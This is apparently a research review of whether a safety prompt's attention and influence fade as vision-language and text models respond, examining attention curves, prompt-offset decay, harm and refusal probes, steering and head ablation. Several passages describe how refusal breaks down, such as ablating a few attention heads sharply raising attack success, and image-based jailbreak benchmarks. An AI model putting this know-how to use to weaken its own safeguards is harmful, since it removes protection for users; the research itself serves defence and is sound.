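The conclusion that fading attention causes a model to abandon its refusal requires a plot of the safety prompt's share of attention against token position in the response, drawn separately for early, middle and late layers. The plot should cover harmful requests that the model initially refuses, and separate the refusals that hold from those that give way. Responses in the second group should be aligned at the token where the model turns away from refusing, such as "However". If fading causes the turn, the share should fall before that token, and it should fall less in the refusals that hold. Repeating the measurement with a neutral sentence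 of the same length in place of the safety prompt would show whether the fall is related to the prompt's safety content.

Researchers have already made such plots for images. *IKOD* (2025) reports attention to the image in eight models, averaged over layers and heads. This attention fell from the beginning to the end of the response by 53% in InternVL3 and 80% in LLaVA-OneVision, but by only 26% in InstructBLIP, which represents an image with 32 tokens. For three of the models, the paper also compares the first and last fifths of the response in each head of every layer. Attention to the image was lower at the end in 91.1% to 99.5% of the heads, so a few unusual heads can't explain the drop in the average for these models.

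Those falls look too large to be explained by dilution alone. If attention were spread equally across tokens, each part of a 676-token input would lose 42% of its share over 500 generated tokens, and less over a shorter response. The comparison is rough because the models' inputs differ in length, but it suggests that attention scores for the image also drop as the response goes on.

Sammani and Deligiannis add the layers. For two sizes of Qwen3-VL they plotted a map with layers on one axis and response tokens on the other, taking the largest share in any head. Attention to the image was strongest in the middle layers early in the response and weak in the last layers throughout. A decline towards the last layers thus happens to images as well, which makes the decline in Zhu and colleagues' plot look less like a specific failure of safety prompts. (It may also be harmless, since removing the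 image tokens partway through a response cost these models little accuracy.)

The same runs contain most of the data needed to plot attention to the text prompt, because the attention shares of the image, text prompt and response add up to one. Sammani and Deligiannis did not include that curve because their question was about images.

### A system prompt over several turns

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the most direct measurement for text in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French," and tracked the share of attention one copy gave to its system prompt. The model was LLaMA2-7B, which takes no images. Their plot covers 12 conversations and one attention head, the 11th in layer 24. The share stayed nearly level while the model wrote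 an answer, but dropped sharply between turns, after the other chatbot had spoken.

If attention were spread equally over all tokens, the pattern would be almost the reverse. With a system prompt of 40 tokens, a first message of 60 and an answer of 200, the prompt's share would fall from 40% to 13.3% while the model wrote its answer. A second message of 60 tokens would then lower it only to 11.1%. Dilution doesn't depend on who wrote a token, so the curve should fall smoothly, fastest at the beginning, with no sudden change between turns. In this head, then, the system prompt lost little attention to the model's own words and a lot to the other speaker's.

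Li and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. Earlier research found that a language model's hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, meaning they point in roughly similar directions. Attention adds vectors with positive weights, and such a sum stays inside any convex cone that contains them. Tokens the model writes in response to its prompt should therefore stay close to the prompt's cone. The other speaker's tokens come from outside and can point anywhere, so they widen the cone, and the system prompt occupies a smaller part of it.

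They prove the first half for a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks or normalisation, on the assumption that each head's value and output matrices also keep vectors inside the cone. For the second half, they show that if a user's tokens point in uniformly random directions in a space of $D$ dimensions, the cone fills the whole space with probability at least $1-\eta$ once the number of tokens reaches

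$$n \ge 4D + 2\log\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2, $D$ is 8,192, so the bound requires more than 32,768 tokens, but the model's context window holds only 4,096. A second result covers less extreme cases: if the conversation raises the cone's dimension from $d_1$ to $d_2$, the system prompt's part of the cone shrinks at least in proportion to $\epsilon^{d_2-d_1}$, where $\epsilon$ is small and measures how far vectors may stray from the cone.

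The weak point of the explanation is that neither result includes attention weights. Tokens inside the prompt's cone might attract as much attention as the prompt does, in which case the prompt's share would fall during an answer after all. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the shapes of the cones without tracking how the tokens are distributed inside them. A simpler possible explanation is that each new message contains a question the model has to attend to in order to answer. The measurement does not depend on either explanation.

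Li and colleagues found that LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt over eight rounds of conversation, but they measured attention in the 7B model. They hypothesise that declining attention to the system prompt explains this behaviour, which led them to develop split-softmax, a rule for increasing the prompt's share of attention. In a separate comparison, the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, which was trained with human feedback, gave the system prompt more attention than the base version did, but the prompt's share still declined.

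The turn from refusal to "However" happens within one answer, where this head's attention to the safety prompt plateaued. The study is therefore evidence against the turn being caused by attention fading along the response, but only limited evidence, because it comes from one head of 1,024 in a text-only model. The study does suggest that a safety prompt might protect less well in the eighth exchange than in the first.

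### Attention that returns to the instruction

Gupta and colleagues followed attention token by token in two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. In their main test, the model receives a picture of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, with an instruction to answer in two sentences of fixed form, first naming the fruit and then solving the puzzle. To average over responses of different lengths, they labelled each token by its role, such as the fruit's name, the switch to the second task or the puzzle's answer.

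Attention to the instruction rose twice, at the start of the response and at the switch. The instruction's share of attention was higher at the switch than at the fruit's name, by 4.4 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 1.2 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The paper gives no such figure for the two smaller models. Attention to the model's own earlier words grew throughout, as dilution would predict, but the instruction still regained attention when the model had to start something new.

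When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention from returning to the instruction at the switch, the share of responses that went on to answer the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 84.2% to 1.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, though nearly all responses still named a fruit.

In a test with two questions about one chart, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's attention to the image rose for each answer rather than declining steadily. Averaging attention by token position over many responses can hide such peaks, because they occur at different positions in different responses.

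In both 7B models, the changes went in the same direction in early, middle and late layers, and the late layers usually had the sharpest peaks. Subtracting the mean removes the average level of attention, so these results are compatible with the kind of low average share in late layers that Zhu and colleagues plotted. But they mean that attention to an instruction may still rise again in such a layer when the instruction is needed.

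None of these tests used a safety prompt, and the responses were short, with a limit of 25 tokens in the fruit test and 128 in the others. Still, "However" after a refusal marks a similar switch, from refusing the request to answering it. If models behave similarly there, attention to the input text may well rise. A tester should record attention to the safety prompt and to the harmful request separately, rather than group them as "the instruction", because it matters which of them receives the increase.

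### Long inputs and the last layer

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, wanted a number cheap enough to monitor while a model runs. Theirs is the attention that the current token gives to the first 64 tokens of the input, or to the whole prompt if it is shorter, averaged over the $H$ heads of the last layer:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{j=1}^{\min(64,\,L_p)} a^{h}_{tj},$$

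where $L_p$ is the length of the prompt. They combine it with two other signals, the drift of the hidden state away from its value at the end of the prompt and the uncertainty of the next-token prediction, into a score for what they call cognitive fatigue (an analogy, as they stress).

In Marwah and colleagues' plot, $A_t$ was close to zero over all 60 generation steps with an input of 1,446 tokens, and much higher with an input of 192 tokens. A large gap is expected, because if attention were spread equally over all tokens, the first 64 would receive 4.4% of it with the long input and 33.3% with the short one at the start, and 4.2% and 25.4% after 60 steps. The long-input share was near zero from the first step, likely because of the input's length, so it did not fade during the response, although Marwah and colleagues describe the result as an early collapse of attention. Image tokens also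 lengthen an input, though all nine models in the study take only text.

Using only the last layer also limits the measurement. Zhu and colleagues found that attention to the safety prompt falls with depth, and Sammani and Deligiannis found that the last layers attend little to images at any point. A value near zero in the last layer does not show how much the earlier layers attend to the prompt.

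Low attention to the prompt was a poor warning sign by itself. Marwah and colleagues tested how well it identified the most repetitive quarter of responses to a set of reasoning questions. It scored 0.31 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, so responses with less attention to the prompt were, if anything, less repetitive. Marwah and colleagues still give attention the largest weight in their combined score because they say it reflects instruction following, which they didn't test. Repetition is a different failure from an abandoned refusal, but the result suggests that not every drop in attention is a sign of trouble.

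### Which kind of fading the measurements support

Only one of these studies measured attention to a safety prompt, and it did so across layers. The evidence on how attention changes with response length covers other parts of the input, and the trend differs between images and instructions.

| Study | Attention to | Fading across layers | Fading along the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Safety prompt, in LLaVA | Yes | Not measured |
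| Li and colleagues | System prompt, in one head of a text-only model | Not measured | No within an answer, yes between turns |
| Gupta and colleagues | Task instruction, in four vision-language models | Not measured as a level | No steady fall, with a rise when the task changes |
| Marwah and colleagues | First 64 input tokens, in text-only models | Not measured, last layer only | Little support, since long inputs gave a low share from the start |
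| Sammani and Deligiannis | Image, in eight vision-language models | Yes, from the middle layers to the last | Yes |
| *IKOD* | Image, in eight vision-language models | Not the question asked | Yes, in nearly all heads of three models |

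## Testing whether the prompt's influence on internal states fades

Testing whether the safety prompt's influence fades requires comparing hidden states under different prompts, because attention alone doesn't measure that influence. A token can attend strongly to the prompt and barely change as a result. The prompt can also affect a token that never attends to it, through the tokens in between or through words the prompt has already led the model to write. In this section, "safety signal" means a pattern in the hidden states that makes a refusal more likely.

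### Two prompts, one continuation

If the model responds once with each prompt, the two responses will usually differ, so a difference between the hidden states at token 200 might reflect the response texts rather than the prompts.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, solves this by putting the same continuation after both prompts. Call the prompts A and B. The prompt offset is the difference between the two hidden states that layer $l$ produces for token $t$ of the continuation:

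$$d_l(t) = h_l^{B}(t) - h_l^{A}(t),$$

where the raised letter shows which prompt came before the continuation. The words after the prompt are identical in the two runs, so any difference must come from the prompt.

Xiang used 400 pairs of prompts. In 100 pairs, the prompts differed by one word. The others were paraphrases, English sentences with French translations, or unrelated sentences. Xiang used eight Wikipedia passages as continuations for each pair. Averaging the offset over these passages keeps the part that the prompt causes regardless of which text follows.

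This shared part shrank roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$. In the deeper layers of trained models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, the exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it shrinks about twelvefold between token 16 and token 1,024, because $64^{0.6} \approx 12$. Each doubling of the length removes about a third of what is left, so it shrinks by the same fraction from token 16 to 32 as from token 512 to 1,024.

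How much the prompts differed hardly affected the rate of fading. In layer 11 of the trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a change of one word. Paraphrases faded more slowly, at 0.59. If safety prompts behave the same way, a more forceful wording would start with more influence but lose the same fraction of it.

Averaging can exaggerate the fading. If the prompt shifts the hidden states in different directions for different passages, the average offset can shrink even if the individual offsets stay the same size. Xiang therefore also measured the size of the offset before averaging. In layers 6 to 11 of Pythia-160m, this gave exponents of 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for the shared part, so most of the fading is a real decrease in the offset's size.

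### Direct and relayed influence

The prompt can influence a later token by a direct path, in which the token attends to the prompt, or by a relayed path, in which it attends to an earlier token of the continuation whose hidden state already contains information from the prompt. The first layer has only the direct path, because the continuation's tokens enter it with the same vectors in both runs.

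Xiang turns this into an inequality. Let $\delta_l(i)$ be the size of the offset at the $i$-th token of the continuation, and $P$ the length of the prompt. Then

$$\delta_l(i) \le k_1\,\frac{P}{i} + k_2\,\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i) + k_3\,\delta_{l-1}(i),$$

where $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ depend on the model's weights. The first term is the direct influence, which falls as $1/i$ because the prompt is a shrinking part of the text. The second is the relayed influence, with $\bar{\delta}_{l-1}(i)$ standing for the average offset over the continuation so far. The third is what the token already carried from the layer below. Applying the inequality layer by layer gives a limit for a model with $L$ layers:

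$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

Relaying the information adds only powers of a logarithm, so the offset must eventually vanish. The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded and that hidden states stay away from zero before the model normalises them.

Trained models would need very long continuations to approach the theorem's limit, which becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between a token's highest and lowest attention scores. In the first three layers of the trained Pythia-160m, $e^{\Delta}$ is above ten million, so a 28-token prompt would need a continuation of hundreds of millions of tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents.

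Training made the prompt's influence fade faster. In layer 11 of Pythia-160m, the decay exponent was 0.36 before training and 0.66 after. Nearly all the offset late in the text came through the relayed path in the untrained model, where that path barely decayed, compared with about half in the deeper layers of the trained model. In those layers, the direct and relayed parts partly cancelled, so their sum decayed faster than either part, and neither alone shows how fast the prompt's influence fades.

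Attention to the prompt predicted the decay of the offset only during a short stretch of training. Before that, it did not reflect the relayed path. Later, attention sinks inside the prompt took most of the attention weight but carried no information specific to that prompt. The nearly level curve in GuardAlign's plot shows that calibration sustains attention to the safety prompt across layers, but the prompt's influence may still be falling.

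### Restoring attention to the prompt

To test whether the falling attention causes the forgetting, Xiang added a bias to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, leaving out the first. For a token at position $q$ of the whole text, the bias is

$$b(q) = \ln\frac{q+1}{P}.$$

If attention is spread equally across all tokens, each prompt token receives a weight of $1/(q+1)$, which shrinks as $q$ grows. The bias offsets this by multiplying $e^{s}$ by $(q+1)/P$. With 32 prompt tokens out of 1,024 in total, the bias adds about 3.5 to the score, which multiplies $e^{s}$ by 32.

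A bias this strong could slow the decay just by disturbing the model, so Xiang also ran a placebo test that applied the same bias to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. The table gives the results for the trained Pythia-160m. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The shrinkage follows from the exponent.

| Tokens that receive the bias | Exponent, layer 6 | Exponent, layer 11 | Shrinkage from token 16 to 1,024, layer 11 | Rise in perplexity |
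|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 15-fold | None |
| Prompt | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.8-fold | 16.1% |
| Start of the continuation (placebo) | 0.34 | 0.53 | 9-fold | 10.3% |

The placebo also slowed the decay, probably because the first tokens after a prompt carry some of its content and can pass it on. The bias on the prompt slowed the decay much more. Fitting that bias separately for each head stopped the decay but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

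The experiment shows that adjusting attention scores is an effective way to change how much of the prompt remains in the hidden states. It gives weaker support to Xiang's conclusion that dilution is necessary for the forgetting. Enough extra attention might sustain the prompt's influence whatever was reducing it, so the bias's success doesn't identify the original cause. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model then follows the prompt, which Xiang examined by trying milder biases as a remedy.

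### How far this applies to a safety prompt

The largest model measured has 1.5 billion parameters. None of the models takes images, and none was trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The prompts were ordinary sentences about subjects other than safety, and the continuations were human-written text unrelated to the prompts, whereas a model's response is closely related to its safety prompt. In a small preliminary run with text that the model wrote itself, the exponents differed by at most 0.1.

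The rate of fading also depends on the length of the input. Xiang's prompts had about 28 tokens. If attention is spread equally over all tokens, the prompt's share falls at token $t$ like a power law with exponent $t/(n+t)$, where $n$ is the length of the input. At token 100, the exponent is 0.78 for a 28-token input and 0.13 for the 676-token input with an image from the previous section. A safety prompt that shares its input with an image may therefore fade much more slowly over a short response than Xiang's exponents suggest, although trained models' preference for recent tokens would make it fade faster.

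A small offset can still affect what a model does. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) uses a similar design on reasoning models. The experimenters replaced the first token of the reasoning, for example "Okay" with "To", kept the next 50 to 200 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue. They describe the first token's influence on the length of the remaining reasoning as persistent. The tasks were school mathematics, but the result suggests that a faded difference is not necessarily harmless.

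### What the written text carries

When a model writes freely, the prompt can influence later text through the words the model has already written. In a small test of free generation, Xiang trained a classifier to tell from a short stretch of text which of two prompts the model had received. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the prompt's language, with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.84 for Pythia-160m (chance is 0.5). The model kept to that language because its own text was already in it; with a fixed continuation, the offset caused by a change of language faded much like the others.

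A refusal could last in the same way. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request they generated five lines of reasoning, and for each of these five answers. Answers that shared their reasoning agreed much more about whether to comply than answers that shared only the request. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was almost fixed once the reasoning was. (The standard deviation of the compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.003.)

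*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that the opening sentence of a model's reasoning could be enough to determine whether it refused. When the reasoning of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters opened with "someone is asking me" how to commit identity theft, the model refused in all 15 runs. When it opened with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do so, the average compliance score was 0.98. The paper also found that earlier reasoning reinforces a refusal.

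This makes the turn at "However" harder to explain by a fading prompt alone, because the refusal already in the response should favor further refusal even if the prompt has lost its influence.

### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model must detect that it is harmful and act on that information. Researchers usually test detection with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those states, but not that the model uses it.

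In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal in the hidden states of three text-only chat models. At the last token of the user's request, hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the template that marks the start of the model's reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Without the template's closing tokens, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

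Zhao and colleagues then used the average difference between the groups at each position as a direction, and pushed the hidden states of harmless requests along it. They asked the models whether each request could cause harm. After a push along the harm direction, the models tended to answer yes, so this direction changed their judgement. The refusal direction readily produces refusals when the model answers the request itself, but the models still answered no to the question about harm, so it mostly changed their wording.

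*SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary how much computation each token receives, shows that a model can internally register a prompt as harmful and still give a harmful answer. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet in six combinations of prompt and layer, changing the decision about computation at one layer during prefill turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer. In some cases, the layer-16 probe clearly identified the prompt as harmful and the changed decision came later.

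#### Where the refusal is written

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured what attention and the feed-forward network (or MLP) each contribute. For recognition, they trained probes on what each module adds to the hidden state. For refusal, they asked how far a hidden state $h$ favours words of refusal as the next token:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \ln\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \ln\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)},$$

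where $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are sets of refusing and complying tokens and $z$ is the score that the model's output layer would give each token. The change in this number when a module adds its output is the refusal that the module writes. Weng and colleagues compared the average change for harmful and harmless prompts, so that a module which favours refusal for every prompt doesn't count.

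They applied this to 18 language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Harm was already readable from the models' internal states before that training, and it did not become systematically easier to read afterwards. The feed-forward networks' contribution to refusal grew in all 18 pairs. The median share of their positive contribution that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% before the training to 64% after it. So the training mostly taught the models to act on harm they could already recognise.

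In six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, harm remained readable from the internal states throughout the reasoning, though somewhat less well in the middle than at the start or end. The feed-forward networks added little refusal signal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Just before the first token of the answer, the amount they added jumped to a median of 16.76, compared with 13.94 at the same point with reasoning switched off.

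Part of this jump may come from the measure. "Sorry" is a natural first word for an answer but an unlikely one in the middle of a thought, so the score would be low during reasoning even if the model was already certain to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora) reports that a probe on the first token of the reasoning predicts whether a model will refuse. The two results are compatible if the model leans towards refusing or complying early on but writes any refusal only when the answer begins. Weng and colleagues' measurements also end where the answer begins, so they don't show whether the feed-forward networks still support a refusal in its second or third sentence.

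In an encouraging result for attention calibration, changing attention in earlier layers shifted the refusal score at the end of the network. Restoring the original outputs of the later feed-forward networks removed much of that shift. Extra attention can therefore affect refusal, but much of its effect on the output depends on those later networks.

#### A drop just before the answer

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, the refusal signal rises when the answer begins. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's hidden state and applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. The predicted probability of refusal rose, levelled off about as high as in safer models, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.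 The safer models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

This fading occurs along the generated text, but it is sudden and always happens at the same place, whereas dilution would produce a gradual decline. The drop was also smaller when Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, and the models then refused more often.

The probe may have learned to detect harmful subject matter rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. If so, the high level during the reasoning would reflect the model's detection of harm, not a tendency to refuse. This would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that harm is readable during reasoning even though little refusal is written.

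Yin and colleagues tested the cause of the drop. They passed the output of each attention head through the probe and found a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that pushed the score down. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%. They caution that a head can serve several purposes, so removing it may damage other abilities, and that models can partly compensate for a missing component.

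The result complicates the idea that more attention to a safety prompt makes a model safer. If a head's output suppresses refusal, it matters which tokens that output comes from. Shifting the head's attention to a safety prompt might weaken the suppression by taking weight from the harmful reasoning, or it might not help.

#### One push or a push at every step

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tried to produce a refusal by strengthening the harm signal directly. They used Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that sometimes complies in one language with a request it refuses in another. The average difference between the model's hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts was nearly the same in all six languages they tested. The change in hidden states that accompanied a refusal was nearly orthogonal to this difference (cosine at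 most 0.10) and was largest in the last layers.

Kompella and Mahajan first added the harm direction in layer 10 during a single pass through the model. Judged from the hidden state at that layer, the refusal token became about 5.5 times as likely. The effect faded across later layers. By layer 14 the token was 1.9 times as likely, and at the output it was less likely than without the added direction.

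They then added the same direction in layer 10 at every step of the generation. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size led it to refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. In a separate sweep over layers, the refusal rate was 93% when they added the direction in layer 8, 80% in layer 10 and 29% in layer 14. The two rates for layer 10, 65% and 80%, suggest that these estimates are rough.

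The comparison between one push and many is not quite fair, because Kompella and Mahajan measured different outcomes. They counted refusals in finished responses for the repeated push, but checked only the probability of the refusal token for the single pass. Its log probability at the output was about −39 with or without the push, so no refusal was about to appear at that point in either case. A single push might still have changed the reasoning in ways that led to a refusal later.

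Even so, the repeated push shows that a model can turn a sustained harm signal into a refusal as it writes. A safety prompt in the context resembles the repeated push more than the single one, because every new token can attend to it again. The analogy is loose, since the push represented harm and not an instruction. The findings about generation also come from this one model.

Late attention also worked against refusal in Sarvam-30B. Halving the last layer's attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered before, and raised perplexity by only 9%. Doubling the output of that layer's feed-forward block, which writes the refusal, more than doubled perplexity and garbled the responses.

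### Following the signal in vision-language models

The studies of harm and refusal so far used only text. In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a safety signal in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B as the models responded to images and text. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at each step of the responses to 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. In a two-dimensional plot, the states for harmful answers, refusals and harmless answers were separate during the first steps, but the boundary between them blurred later in the response.

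That agrees with the report by Tang and colleagues that harmful and harmless requests become harder to tell apart midway through a response. In both cases, though, the model was writing a different text for each request. Late in a response, a hidden state also represents the sentence in progress, so differences between the texts could blur a plot even if the safety signal stayed as strong. Xiang's comparison avoids this problem by using a fixed continuation. Zeng and colleagues also show the blurring only in a plot and don't measure how much separation is lost.

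Their correction uses the harm signal while it is clear. They train a probe on the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests at the end of prefill. During decoding, the system computes the hidden state that each of the most probable next tokens would produce, scores these states with the probe, and samples the next token according to the scores instead of the model's own probabilities. In the early steps, refusals score higher than harmful answers, so after a harmful request the system favours tokens that begin a refusal. A second component adjusts the hidden state after prefill for requests with harmful images, which produce a weaker harm signal than text.

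The table gives attack success rates, here the percentage of responses judged harmful, and scores on MM-Vet, a test of general ability. The researchers judged FigStep responses with Llama Guard 3 and MM-SafetyBench responses with that benchmark's own judging instructions.

| Model | FigStep, without and with SafeSteer | MM-SafetyBench, without and with | MM-Vet, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
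| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.8, 23.4 | 37.6, 30.4 | 31.0, 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2, 1.8 | 15.1, 1.8 | 57.5, 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.6, 0.6 | 2.7, 0.7 | 46.6, 56.0 |

The method works far better on the two Qwen models than on LLaVA. It can choose only among the model's most probable tokens, and if the model has weak refusal training, those tokens may not include a refusing one. With the probe alone, LLaVA's rate on MM-SafetyBench fell only from 37.6% to 35.6%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the probe alone lowered the overall rate from 15.1% to 2.5%, but the paper's figures for the three categories average 5.2%, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

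Correcting more steps, up to 20, did not make the models much safer. Zeng and colleagues explain that a refusal in the first tokens tends to continue by itself. Few of the Qwen models' responses ended up harmful, which supports this explanation. But responses stopped at 128 tokens, and the researchers did not count how many switched from refusing to complying, so the result is weak evidence about longer answers.

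### Recognition, refusal or the instruction

In text-only models, recognition of harm seems to last, since probes detect it throughout the reasoning, even where the model writes little refusal. The evidence that it lasts is weaker for vision-language models. Two studies found that harmful and harmless cases became harder to separate as the response went on. Neither study kept the text fixed.

The evidence better supports the explanation that the model recognizes harm but fails to turn that recognition into refusal. This explanation fits the drop before the answer in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, the separate directions for harm and refusal, and the single changed layer in *SafeDepth*. But these failures occur at particular layers or at the start of an answer, and a response that reverses at "However" has already started with a refusal.

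The influence of an instruction may fade too, as the influence of other prompts does in Xiang's small models. None of these experiments followed a safety prompt through a response. Combining Xiang's method with the finding by Zheng and colleagues that safety prompts move hidden states towards refusal gives a direct test. The tester runs a vision-language model with the safety prompt and again with a neutral sentence of the same length, keeping the image and request the same. Both runs receive the same response, one in which the model had refused and then complied. At each token $t$ the tester computes

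$$p_l(t) = r_l \cdot \big(h_l^{\text{safety}}(t) - h_l^{\text{neutral}}(t)\big),$$

where $r_l$ is the refusal direction in layer $l$, scaled to length 1. The direction should come from tokens inside responses, because one found at the end of the input may mean something else later on.

If $p_l(t)$ falls before "However", and falls less in responses that keep refusing, the instruction is losing its influence. If $p_l(t)$ holds steady while a harm probe's signal weakens, the model's representation of the harm is fading. If both hold steady and the model still goes from refusing to complying, it is failing to convert these signals into a refusal, and keeping attention on the safety prompt would not directly address that failure.

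## Choosing the layers in which to intervene

A method that raises attention to the safety prompt must specify which layers to adjust. Zhu and colleagues apply GuardAlign's calibration in "the middle layers, where visual and textual modalities are most strongly integrated", but in their main text they don't give layer numbers or compare different ranges of layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, "middle" could mean layers 8 to 23 or only 14 to 17.

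Their reason also concerns where the model combines image and text, but extra attention to a safety prompt may help most in other layers. Calibration has to come before the layers that turn its result into a refusal. In the text-only models that Weng and colleagues studied, most of the refusal came from the last quarter of the layers, which still leaves many possible ranges of earlier layers.

The most direct evidence for choosing a range of layers would come from calibrating attention in different layers while keeping everything else the same. Studies of which layers process harmful content can narrow the search. In this section, "safety signal" means information about harm or refusal in the hidden states.

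### Reading refusal words from each layer

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) look for signs of refusal in the hidden state of the last input token, before the model has written anything. They start with a list of words common in a model's refusals of harmful image requests, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They then multiply each layer's hidden state by the matrix the model normally uses after its last layer to score possible next tokens. If the five highest-scoring tokens include a refusal word not yet on the list, they add it, and they repeat the process until hardly any new words turn up.

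The list becomes a vector $r$ with a 1 for each refusal token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. If $z_l$ is the vector of token scores read from layer $l$, the strength of refusal in that layer is the cosine

$$F_l = \frac{z_l \cdot r}{\lVert z_l \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}.$$

Jiang and colleagues average $F_l$ over a few harmful requests and over a few harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference grows in the middle layers and shrinks towards the end. They select the range from the first to the last layer in which the difference is larger than in the final layer. If the differences in a five-layer model were 0.001, 0.005, 0.009, 0.013 and 0.008, they would select the third and fourth layers.

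The area under $F_l$ across the selected layers then serves as a detector of harmful requests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.997 for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench and 0.922 on average over four test sets. The best of the seven rival detectors averaged 0.798. For Qwen-VL the detector was weaker, scoring 0.910 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.826 on average.

When the harmful part of a request was hidden in a generated image, the refusal signal was weaker and peaked in later layers. Attacks with a later peak succeeded more often. Plainly worded harmful requests kept a strong refusal signal even with a matching image, so in this test the weaker, later signal resulted from the indirect request rather than the mere presence of an image.

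Part of the decline towards the last layers may come from using a cosine, which divides by the length of the whole score vector. If the refusal words' scores double while that length triples, the cosine falls by a third. The decline is therefore compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that models produce most of their refusal in the late layers.

### Disabling attention heads

A layer can contain a clear sign of refusal that the model doesn't depend on. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, test for this dependence by switching off attention heads. They take 100 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench that a model refuses and record the hidden states in its last layer. Then they switch off one head at a time and measure how far the main direction of those states rotates. They repeat this with 100 harmless questions about images and discard any head that causes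 some of the largest rotations in both sets, since such a head probably matters for answering in general.

Switching off the five highest-ranked of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads raised the attack success rate by 59 percentage points on requests the model had previously refused. The rise was 67 points for MiniGPT-v2-7B. The paper gives an average rise of 47 points, which implies a rise of only about 15 points for the third model, Qwen-VL-7B, if the average includes it.

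The highest-ranked heads were mostly in earlier layers, but understanding seemed to come later. In plots of MiniGPT-v2's hidden states, harmful and harmless requests were mixed together in the early layers, separated around layer 15 and mixed again in deeper layers. Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that these models judge safety before they have fully understood the input.

The head test counts an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrases, so nonsense from a badly damaged model would also count as a success. Switching off five random heads would show how much of the rise in successful attacks comes from general damage.

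"Early" is also relative, since the proposed remedy changes layer 13 in LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 and layer 17 in Qwen-VL, all near the middle. It replaces that layer's hidden states with their projection onto the states of a slightly later layer, 15 or 18, where understanding is supposedly better. A probe then reads the model's output scores, and the system refuses if the probe detects harm.

The choice of layer had little effect on this probe's accuracy. For LLaVA, accuracy was 98.5% with layer 13 and 97.7% with layer 12 or 14. For Qwen-VL, it was 98.5% with layer 17 and still 95.7% when the researchers went against the method's logic and projected layer 9 onto the earlier layer 7. These figures describe an added detector, so they don't show which layers to change to make the model itself refuse more often.

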